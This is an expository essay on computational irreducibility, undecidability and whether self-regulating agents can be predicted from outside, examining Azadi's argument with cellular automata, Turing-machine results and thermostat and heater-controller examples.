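# Computational irreducibility and whether an autonomous agent's behaviour can be predicted from outside

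## Undecidable questions and the outside predictor

An agent, in the broad sense common to biology, computer science and philosophy, is a system that takes input from its surroundings, changes its own internal state and acts back on those surroundings. A bacterium is an agent in this sense, and on some accounts so is a thermostat. An observer who knows the agent's internal rules, the rules of its surroundings and the starting state of both might be able to work out what the agent will do, or might have to let it run and watch. The observer has to watch if the process is *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nothing finds its outcome substantially faster than running it.

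Poria Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that any system that regulates itself and pursues objectives must be unpredictable from outside, in the strict sense that some questions about its future behaviour are undecidable. Azadi then argues that computational irreducibility follows from this undecidability. The argument depends heavily on the exact mathematical meaning of "undecidable", which is that no algorithm answers all the questions correctly, not that the answers are very hard to know.

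### Agent, environment and predictor

Azadi models the situation as two coupled systems. The agent has a state $s_A$, the environment has a state $s_E$, and time advances in steps. At each step both systems move to a new state, which depends on the system's own present state and on what it receives from the other:

$$s_A(t+1) = T_A\big(s_A(t),\, I_A(s_E(t))\big)$$
$$s_E(t+1) = T_E\big(s_E(t),\, O_A(s_A(t))\big)$$

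The function $I_A$ turns the state of the environment into what the agent senses, and $O_A$ turns the agent's state into an action. The transition functions $T_A$ and $T_E$ determine how the agent and the environment change state. Azadi also gives the agent a goal, defined as a set of joint states of agent and environment.

A thermostat fits easily. Its state is "on" or "off", and the room's state is its temperature in whole degrees, which rises by one per step while the thermostat is on and falls by one while it is off. The thermostat switches on below 19 degrees, switches off above 21, and otherwise stays as it is. Suppose the thermostat is initially "off" and the room is at 15 degrees. A few lines of arithmetic show that the temperature drops to 14, climbs to 23, and then swings between 23 and 17 forever.

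The outside predictor is an algorithm that receives a full description of these functions and of the start state, and its answer does not affect the agent. This makes prediction easier than it would be for a real observer, who would have to guess at much of the description and deal with noise from the world. If prediction still fails, the failure is not due to a lack of information.

Prediction can mean finding the state at a given time, such as how warm the room is at step 500. If the transition functions are computable, a predictor can always find this by applying them 500 times. The only open question is whether some method is faster, which is the question of irreducibility.

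A *reachability question* has no time limit. It is the question whether the system, from a given start state, will ever enter a state with a certain property. Azadi calls this the External Prediction Problem, and his undecidability claim is about it. Running the system settles the matter if the answer is yes, because sooner or later the state turns up. If the answer is no, a million uneventful steps leave open what happens on the next one. (The thermostat is an easy case because it returns to a joint state it has already been in, and a deterministic system that does so must repeat itself from there on.)

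Finally, one might ask whether there is any input on which the agent would do a certain thing. Someone about to install a control program in a crane cares more about this than about any single run.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

A proof that no algorithm can do something requires a definition of an algorithm. Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a machine with a finite number of internal conditions and an unlimited tape, divided into squares that each hold one symbol or none. The machine scans one square at a time, and its condition and the scanned symbol determine what it does next. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its condition. Mathematicians generally accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that some Turing machine can work out anything a person can work out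 by following fixed rules.

A Turing machine is an example of the coupled model. The control unit is the agent and the tape is the environment. Each move of the machine corresponds to two steps of the model, one to read and one to write.

Turing then showed how to write any machine's table of rules as a string of symbols. He also constructed a single *universal* machine that reads such a string from its tape and computes whatever the described machine would. Programs can therefore serve as input to other programs.

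The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops on that input. If an algorithm H could do this without error, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to predict whether p stops when run on its own text. If H predicts that p stops, D enters an endless loop; otherwise, D stops at once. When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops if H predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts that it will stop. H is wrong about D in both cases, so no such algorithm exists.

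D contains its own copy of H, which it uses to compute the prediction and then do the opposite. Keeping the prediction secret from D therefore doesn't help the predictor.

Textbooks usually credit this argument to Turing. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in his paper and that he meant his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Turing proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. This problem is nearly the same as the halting problem, since each can be converted into the other by making a machine stop as soon as it prints the symbol, or print the symbol just before it stops. The printing version is arguably more natural for questions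 about agents, because printing is an act.

Hamkins and Nenu also trace the difficulty to programs that run forever without repeating, which no algorithm can recognise in general. If a program stops or falls into a repeating loop, running it will eventually show this. A system with only finitely many joint states therefore poses no undecidable reachability questions, because it must eventually repeat itself.

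### An agent that waits

A *reduction* uses the undecidability of one problem to prove that another is undecidable. It shows that an algorithm for the new problem could be used to solve the halting problem. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, none can solve the new problem either.

For any program p and input x, we can build an agent in a room with a lamp that is initially off. At each step, the agent runs one step of p on x in its own memory, and it switches the lamp on only when p stops. The lamp therefore comes on if and only if p stops on x. Since the agent can be built mechanically from p and x, a predictor that could correctly tell whether the lamp will ever come on for every such agent would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

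The environment here is simple, and the agent's one act is trivial. All of the difficulty in predicting the agent comes from what it may be computing before it acts.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies this construction to programs that might perform a harmful action, such as a dangerous command to a device. No algorithm can decide from a program's text whether the program will ever perform the action on a given input, or whether it will do so on at least one input. (The proof of the second result uses a waiting program that ignores its input.) In both versions, running each program on more and more inputs for more and more steps eventually identifies every harmful one, but no comparable procedure confirms all the safe ones. A deadline makes the question decidable for a given input. For example, running a program for a thousand steps shows whether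 it performs the action in that time.

Some questions about agents are even harder than the halting problem. An agent that maintains a goal must keep returning to it. Whether it will return infinitely often is a question of the same form as the central problem of Turing's paper, which was whether a machine goes on producing digits forever. Hamkins and Nenu explain that even a device that could answer every halting question could not decide this problem.

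### Rice's theorem

The lamp question is about one act, but Rice (1953) proved a much more general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program does, so that two programs with the same behaviour either both have it or both lack it. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

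Rice's theorem does not cover properties of how the code is written. Swarthmore's *Note on Rice's Theorem* lists some examples, including having more than three states, using a dollar sign as a tape symbol, and accepting some string within 100 steps. Speed is not semantic in Rice's sense, even though it sounds like behaviour, because two programs that accept exactly the same strings can run at different speeds.

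Rice's theorem concerns the results that programs produce. An agent can act without ever producing a final result, so Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for sequences of actions. The proof uses the waiting agent again. Take a property of these sequences that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that never acts lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. Given any program e, we can write a new program that first simulates e without acting and then, if the simulation ends, behaves exactly like q. The new program has the property if e halts and lacks it if e does not, so a method for deciding the property would also decide halting. If a program that never acts has the property, the same argument applies to the property's opposite.

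Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not imply that any particular agent is impossible to analyse. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and the thermostat is an ordinary example.

### One question or infinitely many

The same caution applies to every result so far, and it matters for a claim about "any autonomous system". In the sense used here, only a family of questions can be undecidable. Poonen (2012) points out in *Undecidable problems* that for a single yes-or-no question, some algorithm outputs the correct answer, even if nobody knows which one. For example, the question might be whether the lamp will ever come on, given one agent in one environment from one start state. One program prints "yes" and another prints "no", and one of them is right.

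Mathematics supplies real examples of this. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes a short program that checks the even numbers in order and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes, so it halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A similar program exists for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. For a long time nobody knew whether that program would halt. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. So the program never halts, and the algorithm that prints "no" was correct.

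Any finite set of yes-or-no questions is also decidable. An appendix to a physics paper, *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), gives the argument. There are $2^\nu$ possible tables of answers to $\nu$ questions, one of which is correct, and an algorithm that reads from that table decides the whole set.

The meaning of an undecidability result depends on what varies. In Rice's theorem the program varies, whereas Azadi's definition fixes the agent, the environment and the property, and varies the start state. Behaviour is undecidable under this definition if no single machine answers correctly for every start state. Even one fixed agent's behaviour can be undecidable in this sense, just as the halting problem is undecidable for a single universal machine, because that machine's input can encode any other program.

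Poonen distinguishes a second sense of "undecidable", which applies to single statements. A statement is undecidable in this sense, or *independent*, if a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes it. The two senses are connected, and the connection shows that the outside predictor's problem also arises for individual agents. Choose axioms that a program can list, that are strong enough to check any finite run of a machine, and that prove only true statements about such runs. If these axioms settled the lamp question for every waiting agent, a predictor could answer it by searching through all possible proofs, and the family would be decidable, which it is not. So there are infinitely many agents for which the axioms leave the question open. For each of them the lamp stays dark forever, because if it came on, a record of the run up to that moment would be a proof. Stronger axioms settle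 more cases, but some remain open under any system that meets these conditions.

### Measuring what a description needs

One more tool is necessary, because Azadi uses it to define irreducibility. The *conditional Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x given a string y, written $K(x|y)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y for free:

$$K(x|y) = \min_p \{\, |p| : U(p,y) = x \,\}$$

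Here U is a fixed universal machine and $|p|$ is the length of the program p. A different choice of U changes the value by at most a constant that does not depend on x or y.

Let y be the record of a million coin tosses, and let x be the same record with heads and tails swapped. $K(x|y)$ is tiny, because a short program can turn y into x by swapping every symbol. Without y, almost any such record takes a program of about a million bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* shows by counting that for more than three quarters of all strings of a given length, no program is more than two bits shorter than the string. Knowing y would barely shorten the program for a record of new tosses.

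No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

K measures a program's length, not its running time. Let y be the start state of a deterministic agent and its environment, and let x be their joint state a trillion steps later. A program that computes x from y needs only the transition rules, the number one trillion (about 40 bits) and an instruction to apply the rules that many times. If the rules are short, $K(x|y)$ is small, even if computing x requires carrying out all trillion steps.

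## What computational irreducibility means

Predicting the thermostat of the previous section takes very little work. From step 10 onwards, the thermostat and the room repeat the same cycle of twelve joint states. Step 500 comes 490 steps later, and dividing 490 by 12 leaves a remainder of 10, so the room is as warm as it was at step 20, which is 21 degrees. The predictor can work this out from a run of 22 steps and one division, instead of a run of 500 steps.

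Theoretical physicists have mostly looked for shortcuts of this kind, but Stephen Wolfram's *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) suggested that they may be the exception. A physical system carries out a computation as it changes, and anything that predicts it is also a physical system carrying out a computation. The predictor can reach the outcome first only if its computations are more sophisticated than the system's own. If the system can act as a universal computer, no predictor has that advantage, and the only ways to learn the outcome are to simulate the system or watch it. Wolfram called this computational irreducibility, and he expected it in many non-universal systems too.

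In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram defined irreducibility as the lack of any way to predict a system without "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself takes. The word "almost" is necessary because small savings are always possible. As Wolfram points out, any rule can be replaced with a more complicated one that does several steps at once. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) cites a theorem to this effect for Turing machines, known as linear speed-up. It states that a machine with more tapes can do the same job faster by any constant factor, apart from the time it takes to read the input. A real shortcut has to speed up the computation by a factor that grows with the number of steps.

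### A process with a shortcut

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step, each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule specifies the outcome for each of the eight possible neighbourhoods, so there are 256 possible rules. The eight outcomes, read as a binary number, give the rule's number.

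| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. From a single black cell, the first rows are:

```
step 0:      1
step 1:     101
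step 2:    10001
step 3:   1010101
step 4:  100000001
```

Each cell is the sum of its two upper neighbours, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Pascal's triangle grows in the same way, by adding neighbouring numbers, so the pattern is Pascal's triangle with black for odd numbers and white for even ones. Wolfram gives the formula. The cell n places to the right of the centre at step t has the colour

$$c(t,n) = \binom{t}{(t+n)/2} \bmod 2$$

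if t + n is even, and is white otherwise.

Calculating a large binomial coefficient would be slow, but the formula uses only its parity. By a theorem that Édouard Lucas published in 1878, $\binom{t}{k}$ is odd exactly when the binary form of t has a 1 in every place where that of k has a 1. At step 5, for example, t is 101 in binary, so the coefficient is odd for k = 1 (001) and even for k = 2 (010).

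For the centre cell at step 1,000,000, t is 11110100001001000000 in binary and k is 500,000. In binary, k has a 1 in the 32,768s place, where t has a 0, so the cell is white. This takes at most 20 comparisons of digits, whereas direct simulation would take about a trillion cell updates, because the row gains two cells at every step. The digits also give the number of black cells in the row. Since t contains seven 1s, there are $2^7$, or 128, out of about two million.

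How much computation a shortcut saves depends on the question. Producing the whole row at step n requires at least writing down its 2n + 1 cells. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore estimate that the nth row of Rule 90 takes about n steps to compute directly and about n² by simulation, which is still a large and growing gap.

### Rules 30 and 110

Rule 30 is defined almost the same way as Rule 90. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of "left" and "right" is black. Under Rule 30, it becomes black if exactly one of "left" and "centre or right, or both" is black. With this change the simple addition no longer works, and a single black cell produces a pattern that looks largely random. Wolfram reports spending "a huge amount of time" looking for a direct way to compute the colour of a cell, and his lack of success first led him to the idea of irreducibility. A few predictions are still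 easy. For example, every cell more than t places from the centre is still white at step t.

Failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists, as Langton's ant shows. The ant moves over a grid of squares. It turns right on a black square and left on a white one, then flips the square's colour and moves forward one square. According to Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, an ant on a blank grid takes about 10,000 seemingly random steps, then starts to build a straight line by repeating a pattern of 104 steps for ever. Zwirn counts the ant among the candidates for irreducibility, but this run doesn't qualify, because once the line is heading into untouched white squares, a division by 104 gives the ant's position at any later step. Someone who had watched only the first 9,000 steps would have had no reason to expect the repeating pattern.

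The evidence for Rule 110 is better than an irregular pattern. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes how the rule can imitate any Turing machine. The starting row encodes the machine and its tape in a central pattern with a different repeating pattern on each side. The construction uses an intermediate device, a cyclic tag system, which repeatedly deletes the first symbol of a word and, if that symbol was a Y, appends the next entry from a fixed list. In the automaton, groups of moving patterns represent the symbols and the list entries, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) illustrates, and their collisions carry out the deletions and additions.

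Rule 110 is therefore universal, and by Wolfram's 1985 argument it must be irreducible, at least for some starting rows. Others are easy to predict, such as a row of white cells, which stays white for ever. Cook's proof uses carefully built, infinitely long rows, so it does not cover the run from a single black cell.

### A formal definition

Wolfram's idea requires that nothing reach the nth state sooner than the simulation does, and that nothing reach it without passing through the earlier states. Zwirn and Delahaye observe that the second requirement fails if taken literally. A program could run Rule 110 with black and white swapped throughout, and swap them back only at the end. It would never produce any of the intermediate rows, but it would not be a shortcut. A good definition has to treat it as following the same path as the ordinary simulation.

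Zwirn (2013) refined their solution in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*. The refined version uses a function f, where f(n) might be the state of a process after n steps, encoded as a number. This version has four parts.

1. An *enumerating machine* for f receives n and writes f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n), in order. Direct simulation works like this. An enumerating machine is *efficient* if no other enumerating machine is faster by more than a constant factor.
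2. An *approximation* to an enumerating machine writes other results, $r_1$ to $r_n$, each of which is close to the corresponding value of f. "Close" means that a single helper machine can turn $r_i$ into f(i) quickly. If the fastest possible machine of any kind needs time T*(n) to find f(n), the helper may take time of the order of T*(n)/n, which is one average step's share of the work.
3. A computation of f(n) is *based on* an approximation if it runs the approximation to obtain $r_n$ and then uses the helper to turn $r_n$ into f(n).
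4. The function f is *strongly irreducible* if, for every machine that computes f, there is an approximation on which its computation is based for every n. It is *irreducible* if this holds for infinitely many n.

In the example with swapped colours, $r_i$ is the swapped row and the helper swaps it back. The weaker notion in part 4 covers functions that are hard to compute only some of the time. For example, if we insert a 1 after every value of a strongly irreducible function, half of the new function's values are trivial to compute, but the other half are as hard as before.

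Zwirn proves that no machine computes a strongly irreducible function faster than an efficient enumerating machine, except by a constant factor. The proof converts any supposed rival into an enumerating machine. By definition the rival runs an approximation. Interrupt it whenever it writes some $r_i$, let the helper compute f(i), write that down and carry on. There are n interruptions, each costing at most about T*(n)/n, so together they cost about T*(n), which is no more than the order of the rival's own running time. The modified rival enumerates f in essentially the same time as before, and no enumerating machine beats an efficient one by more than a constant factor. For functions that are merely irreducible, the same bound holds at infinitely many n. (Zwirn assumes that a fastest machine exists. A theorem of Manuel Blum shows that some artificial functions have none.)

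The theorem gives the consequences of irreducibility, but proving that a function is irreducible is much harder. In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye listed some candidates, including the powers of 2 in ordinary decimal notation, Rule 30 and Rule 110. But the powers of 2 are not irreducible, because squaring 2 ten times gives $2^{1024}$ and skips nearly all of the powers in between. For large n, writing out every power up to $2^n$ takes a number of digits proportional to n², whereas repeated squaring with fast multiplication takes only slightly more than n steps. In 2013 Zwirn made the same observation about the path for powers of 3.

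Rule 110 is provably universal, but its irreducibility in this sense was still a conjecture in 2023. When Zwirn returned to the subject that year, he wrote that nobody could yet prove that even one irreducible function exists.

*The Slowdown Theorem* (Gorard, 2018) offers a proof that some physical systems are irreducible, but it uses a much simpler definition, under which a computation on one fixed input is reducible if some machine gets the same output in fewer steps. This makes almost every computation reducible, because a machine that has the answer stored can print it. The proof also has a gap. It describes a system that runs its own predictor and then does the opposite of what it predicts. But the assumption being refuted allows a different predictor for each system, and the proof doesn't show that a system can contain the one that predicts it.

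The formal definition concerns exact states. A process could satisfy it while some coarse summary of its states remained easy to predict.

### What complexity theory proves

Gorard's idea does work against a single predictor that must handle every program. The argument is the halting problem argument with a deadline added. Suppose that, for any program and any large number t, an algorithm H could tell in far fewer than t steps whether the program will stop within t steps. As before, let D be a program that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of what H predicts. Because H finishes early, D still has time to stop before the deadline if H predicts that it won't, so H is wrong either way.

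This reasoning is the core of the *time hierarchy theorem*, which states that machines with more time can solve more problems. For example, Zwirn and Delahaye note that some functions can be computed in about n² log² n steps but not in about n² steps. They conclude that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about log² n.

Whether a waiting agent's lamp will be on by step t is decidable, but the theorem implies that no predictor can answer correctly for every such agent in far fewer than t steps. This result is unconditional, and it is the closest result here to a proof of Wolfram's original claim. It applies to the family of agents as a whole, so individual agents can still be easy to predict. For example, a glance at one agent's program is enough to see that it counts to a trillion and stops.

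The theorem also provides functions that no machine can compute much faster than by enumeration. One example is a function f for which f(n) takes about $2^n$ steps to compute and no machine can compute all of its values in substantially fewer. Each value takes about twice as many steps as the one before, so computing all of the earlier values as well only doubles the work. Such a function meets Wolfram's requirement about speed, up to modest factors, but nobody has proved that his requirement about the path is met.

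Complexity theorists also study whether many processors running in parallel could compute a process's outcome before the process reaches it. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input size. The class *NC* contains those that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. For an input of size one million, the base-2 logarithm is about 20.

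One prediction problem is to find the colour of one cell after t steps from a given starting row, with t counted as the size of the input. For a one-dimensional automaton, simulation takes about t² updates on one processor, so the problem is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. With a processor for every cell, simulation still takes about t rounds, as Griffeath and Moore (1996) explain in *Life Without Death is P-complete*. Rule 90 allows a much faster method from any starting row. The cell's colour is the sum, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, of the starting cells whose binomial coefficients are odd. The processors can pick out these cells simultaneously and add them in pairs, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps.

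Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so no polylogarithmic parallel method can do it unless NC equals P. A problem in P is *P-complete* if every other problem in P can be converted into it using only a logarithmic amount of memory, so a polylogarithmic parallel method for one P-complete problem would give one for all of P. The earlier universality proof did not establish P-completeness, because its chain of simulations was exponentially slower than the Turing machine it simulated. Neary and Woods reduced the slowdown to polynomial.

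Most researchers think that NC and P are different, but *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017) presents this as a belief, not a theorem. It also calls simulation optimal when a prediction problem is P-complete, which overstates the result. Even if NC and P differ, P-completeness excludes only polylogarithmic parallel time. It does not exclude substantial shortcuts, such as predicting Rule 110 in √t parallel rounds or in $t^{1.5}$ updates on one processor.

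P-completeness also describes all starting states together, so individual runs can still be easy to predict. *Nontrivial Turmites* proves P-completeness for almost every rule in the family that includes Langton's ant, but the ant's run on a blank grid is easy to predict after about 10,000 steps.

### Randomness, chaos and long runs

An irreducible process need not be random. Each row of Rule 30 has low Kolmogorov complexity, however long it takes to compute. Wolfram therefore distinguishes irreducibility from incompressibility. Conversely, a record of coin tosses is incompressible, but a computer that has stored it can print it immediately.

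Zwirn and Delahaye considered and rejected a definition based on Kolmogorov complexity, which would have required the complexity of the nth state to exceed that of the number n by some constant. They object that this would admit an automaton that adds a black cell to each end of its row at every step, although anyone can write down its nth row without simulating it. The definition also fails for a process that outputs a single yes or no, because one bit never has high complexity, even when it is hard to compute. The same objection applies to Charles Bennett's *logical depth*, which is roughly the time that the shortest program for a string takes to produce it. Depth also allows each state to have its own shortest program, whereas irreducibility concerns a single program that must work for every n.

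Chaos limits prediction by a different route, which depends on imprecise measurement. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the usual formula for how far ahead one can predict:

$$T(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\delta}{C\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the error in the measurement of the starting state, δ is the largest tolerable error in the prediction, λ is the rate at which errors grow and C is a constant. Reducing ε extends the useful prediction only slowly. One example is a system that starts with a number between 0 and 1 and, at each step, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. The error doubles each time, so knowing the first 30 binary digits of the starting number allows fewer than 30 steps of useful prediction.

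If the starting number is exactly 1/7, however, the sequence is 1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 1/7 and so on, and the remainder when t is divided by 3 gives the state at step t. The same chaotic rule therefore has an easy shortcut when there is no measurement error. In Rule 110, by contrast, each cell is exactly black or white, and prediction remains difficult even when the starting row is fully known. The outside predictor in Azadi's argument also receives the exact start state, so chaos cannot explain why it fails.

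A long run can still be reducible, as a million steps of Rule 90 show. But irreducibility can make a long run unavoidable in practice, even for finite systems, whose reachability questions are all decidable. A row of N cells has $2^N$ possible states and must repeat itself within that many steps. For 300 cells the limit is about $10^{90}$ steps, far more than any computer could carry out. Wolfram notes that if the automaton is universal, determining the fate of a pattern in such a row is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists widely conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists for these problems.

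## Does self-regulation make a system irreducible?

Azadi attributes irreducibility to autonomous systems, meaning systems that regulate themselves and pursue objectives. Other researchers use "autonomous" in quite different senses. In *Autonomy: What is it?*, which introduces a journal issue on the subject, Boden (2008) warned readers not to expect the issue's definitions to be equivalent, or even consistent with one another. An argument about autonomy may therefore hold for only some senses of the word.

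### Rival meanings of autonomy

One sense of self-regulation comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines. W. Ross Ashby, one of its founders, described a regulator as something that keeps certain essential variables, such as body temperature, within acceptable limits despite disturbances. A thermostat does this by feedback, responding to the deviation a disturbance causes because it has no other information about the disturbance. Ashby concluded that such a regulator can never be perfect, since small errors have to occur before it can prevent large ones. Its goal comes from outside it, for example from the person who sets the thermostat.

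*Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) calls this kind of autonomy behavioural. All animals and most robots have it, and on some accounts so do thermostats. Constitutive autonomy is much rarer, because it requires a system to produce and maintain itself. The biologist Francisco Varela tied it to *operational closure*. A system is operationally closed if its processes depend on one another for their production and together make the system a distinct unit. In a cell, for example, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together.

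Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others later restated closure in terms of constraints, which steer a process while staying much the same themselves, as an enzyme does in a reaction. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) describe an organism as a set of constraints that depend on and help to maintain each other. Such a system still exchanges matter, energy and information with its surroundings, as Mossio (2013) explains in *Closure, causal*.

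Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, proposed a number instead of a yes-or-no criterion. Let $S_n$ be the system's state at step n and $E_n$ the state of its environment. The measure is

$$A_m = H(S_{n+1}\,|\,E_n,\dots,E_{n-m}) - H(S_{n+1}\,|\,S_n,E_n,\dots,E_{n-m})$$

where H is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the system's next state. The first term is large if the environment's recent history leaves the next state open. The second is small if the system's own present state then settles it. A system that merely copies its environment scores zero, because the first term is zero. A system that tosses a coin at every step also scores zero, because its present state says nothing about the next toss. But a system that ignores its environment and cycles through four states scores two bits, if it is equally likely to be at any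 point in the cycle.

Systems score higher on this measure when they are predictable in a certain sense. *Hybrid Life* (2022) describes a related proposal by Krakauer and colleagues that a system has more agency the better its own past predicts its future. Neither proposal directly contradicts Azadi, because both concern information, not computing time. The four-state cycle scores two bits whether each new state takes one operation to compute or a trillion. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) notes that the second term is zero for deterministic agents. This leaves only the uncertainty of an observer who sees the agent's inputs but not its inner state, whereas Azadi's outside predictor sees both.

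### Azadi's definitions

Azadi's Definition 4 states that an agent is autonomous if and only if it meets three conditions.

1. *Internal state independence.* The agent keeps and updates internal states that its immediate input does not fully determine.
2. *Generative decision-making.* Its transition function has a component $g(s_A)$, derived from its internal logic, which generates actions that outside stimuli do not completely fix in advance.
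3. *Effective environmental coupling.* The agent can read from its environment and write to it.

Azadi points out that these conditions do not presuppose any particular computational power. If the definition already included universality or unpredictability, using it to argue for either would be circular.

Azadi's Definition 5 includes unpredictability in the definition of operational closure, so anyone who uses it to argue that closed systems are unpredictable has assumed the conclusion. Its third clause requires that no algorithm with resources r correctly predict the system's state for every environmental state and every later time. Azadi takes this to mean that no algorithm can predict the system more efficiently than direct simulation. Varela's definition has no such requirement.

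Read literally, the clause is also far too weak. If r is a fixed number of steps, even the thermostat from the first section satisfies it. The thermostat's state at step t depends on the remainder when t is divided by 12, and finding that remainder requires reading every digit of t. For large enough t, reading the digits alone takes more than r steps.

So the entailment has to come from Definition 4, together with the ability to regulate oneself and pursue a goal.

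### A heater with a memory

The thermostat already satisfies Definition 4, but its predictability might seem to be a special case, since it has few states and must soon repeat itself. A slightly better heater controller never returns to the same state. Let y be the room's deviation from its target temperature, in degrees, and let z be a running total of past shortfalls, which the controller stores. At each step,

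$$y(t+1) = (1-k_p)\,y(t) + k_i\,z(t)$$
$$z(t+1) = z(t) - y(t)$$

The constant $k_p$ sets how strongly the heater reacts to the present deviation, and $k_i$ sets how strongly it reacts to the stored total. Engineers call this proportional–integral control. If $k_p = 0.5$ and an open window removes one degree per step, a heater without memory leaves the room two degrees too cold for as long as the window is open. With $k_i = 0.1$, the total rises to 10, which adds enough heat to replace the degree lost at each step, and the room returns to its target.

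With the window shut and the room initially five degrees too cold, the run looks like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation y | −5 | −2.5 | −0.75 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 1.33 | 1.04 | 0.42 |
| Stored total z | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.25 | 7.88 | 5.57 | 3.01 | 0.55 |

The room's temperature overshoots the target by a degree and a third, then stays within a thousandth of a degree of it from step 36 onwards.

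To predict the state after a million steps, write the two equations as a matrix:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each step multiplies the pair (y, z) by M, so a million steps multiply it by $M^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Squaring M gives $M^2$, squaring that gives $M^4$, and 19 squarings give $M^{524{,}288}$. Because 1,000,000 has seven 1s in binary, multiplying the starting pair by the seven corresponding powers of M gives the answer. If the predictor wants every decimal place, the numbers become very long. But step-by-step simulation has to handle those long numbers at nearly every step, so the shortcut is still faster by a factor that grows with the length of the run.

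Reachability questions about the temperature are also easy, such as whether the room will ever be more than two degrees too warm. For this starting state, the deviation at step t is never more than about $8.2 \times 0.775^t$ degrees. This bound is below two from step 6 onwards, so only steps 0 to 5 need checking. The highest deviation in those steps is 1.29 degrees, so the room is never more than two degrees too warm.

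The controller satisfies every clause of Definition 4. Steps 4 and 8 show that its input does not determine its internal state. The readings are almost the same, 1.01 and 1.04, but the room goes on warming after step 4 and cools after step 8, because the stored totals differ. The term $k_i z$ is a plain example of the component $g(s_A)$. When the room is exactly on target, the heater still raises or lowers its output according to what it has stored. The third clause is obvious, since the controller reads the temperature and changes it. (In Azadi's model an action depends only on the agent's own state, whereas this heater also reacts directly to y. Storing each reading for one step before acting on it removes the discrepancy. The matrix then has three rows, and the system still settles.)

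The controller also has a goal in Azadi's sense, for example the set of joint states in which the room is within half a degree of the target. It reaches this set and stays there. Autonomy in this sense therefore does not entail irreducibility, since the system regulates itself, pursues an objective and meets Definition 4, yet anyone can compute its future with about 20 matrix squarings.

### What "genuine" autonomy might add

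A defender of Azadi could reply that a heater isn't *genuinely* autonomous. Azadi often uses the word "genuine", and in Definition 13 denies genuine agency to all artificial intelligence, however complex. But Definition 4 is stated with "if and only if", so the reply adds a fourth condition, and whether it succeeds depends on what that condition is.

It cannot be unpredictability, because that would make the thesis true by definition. Azadi's second clause comes close to this by calling the agent a source of "novel behaviors". If "novel" only means that the agent acts on its own internal state, the heater satisfies the clause. If it means that nobody could have predicted the action, the conclusion is built into the clause.

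An agent can choose its own goals and still be computationally reducible. If a heater set its target to the average temperature of the previous week, nobody would have given it that target. The equations would still be linear, though, and the predictor would only need a larger matrix.

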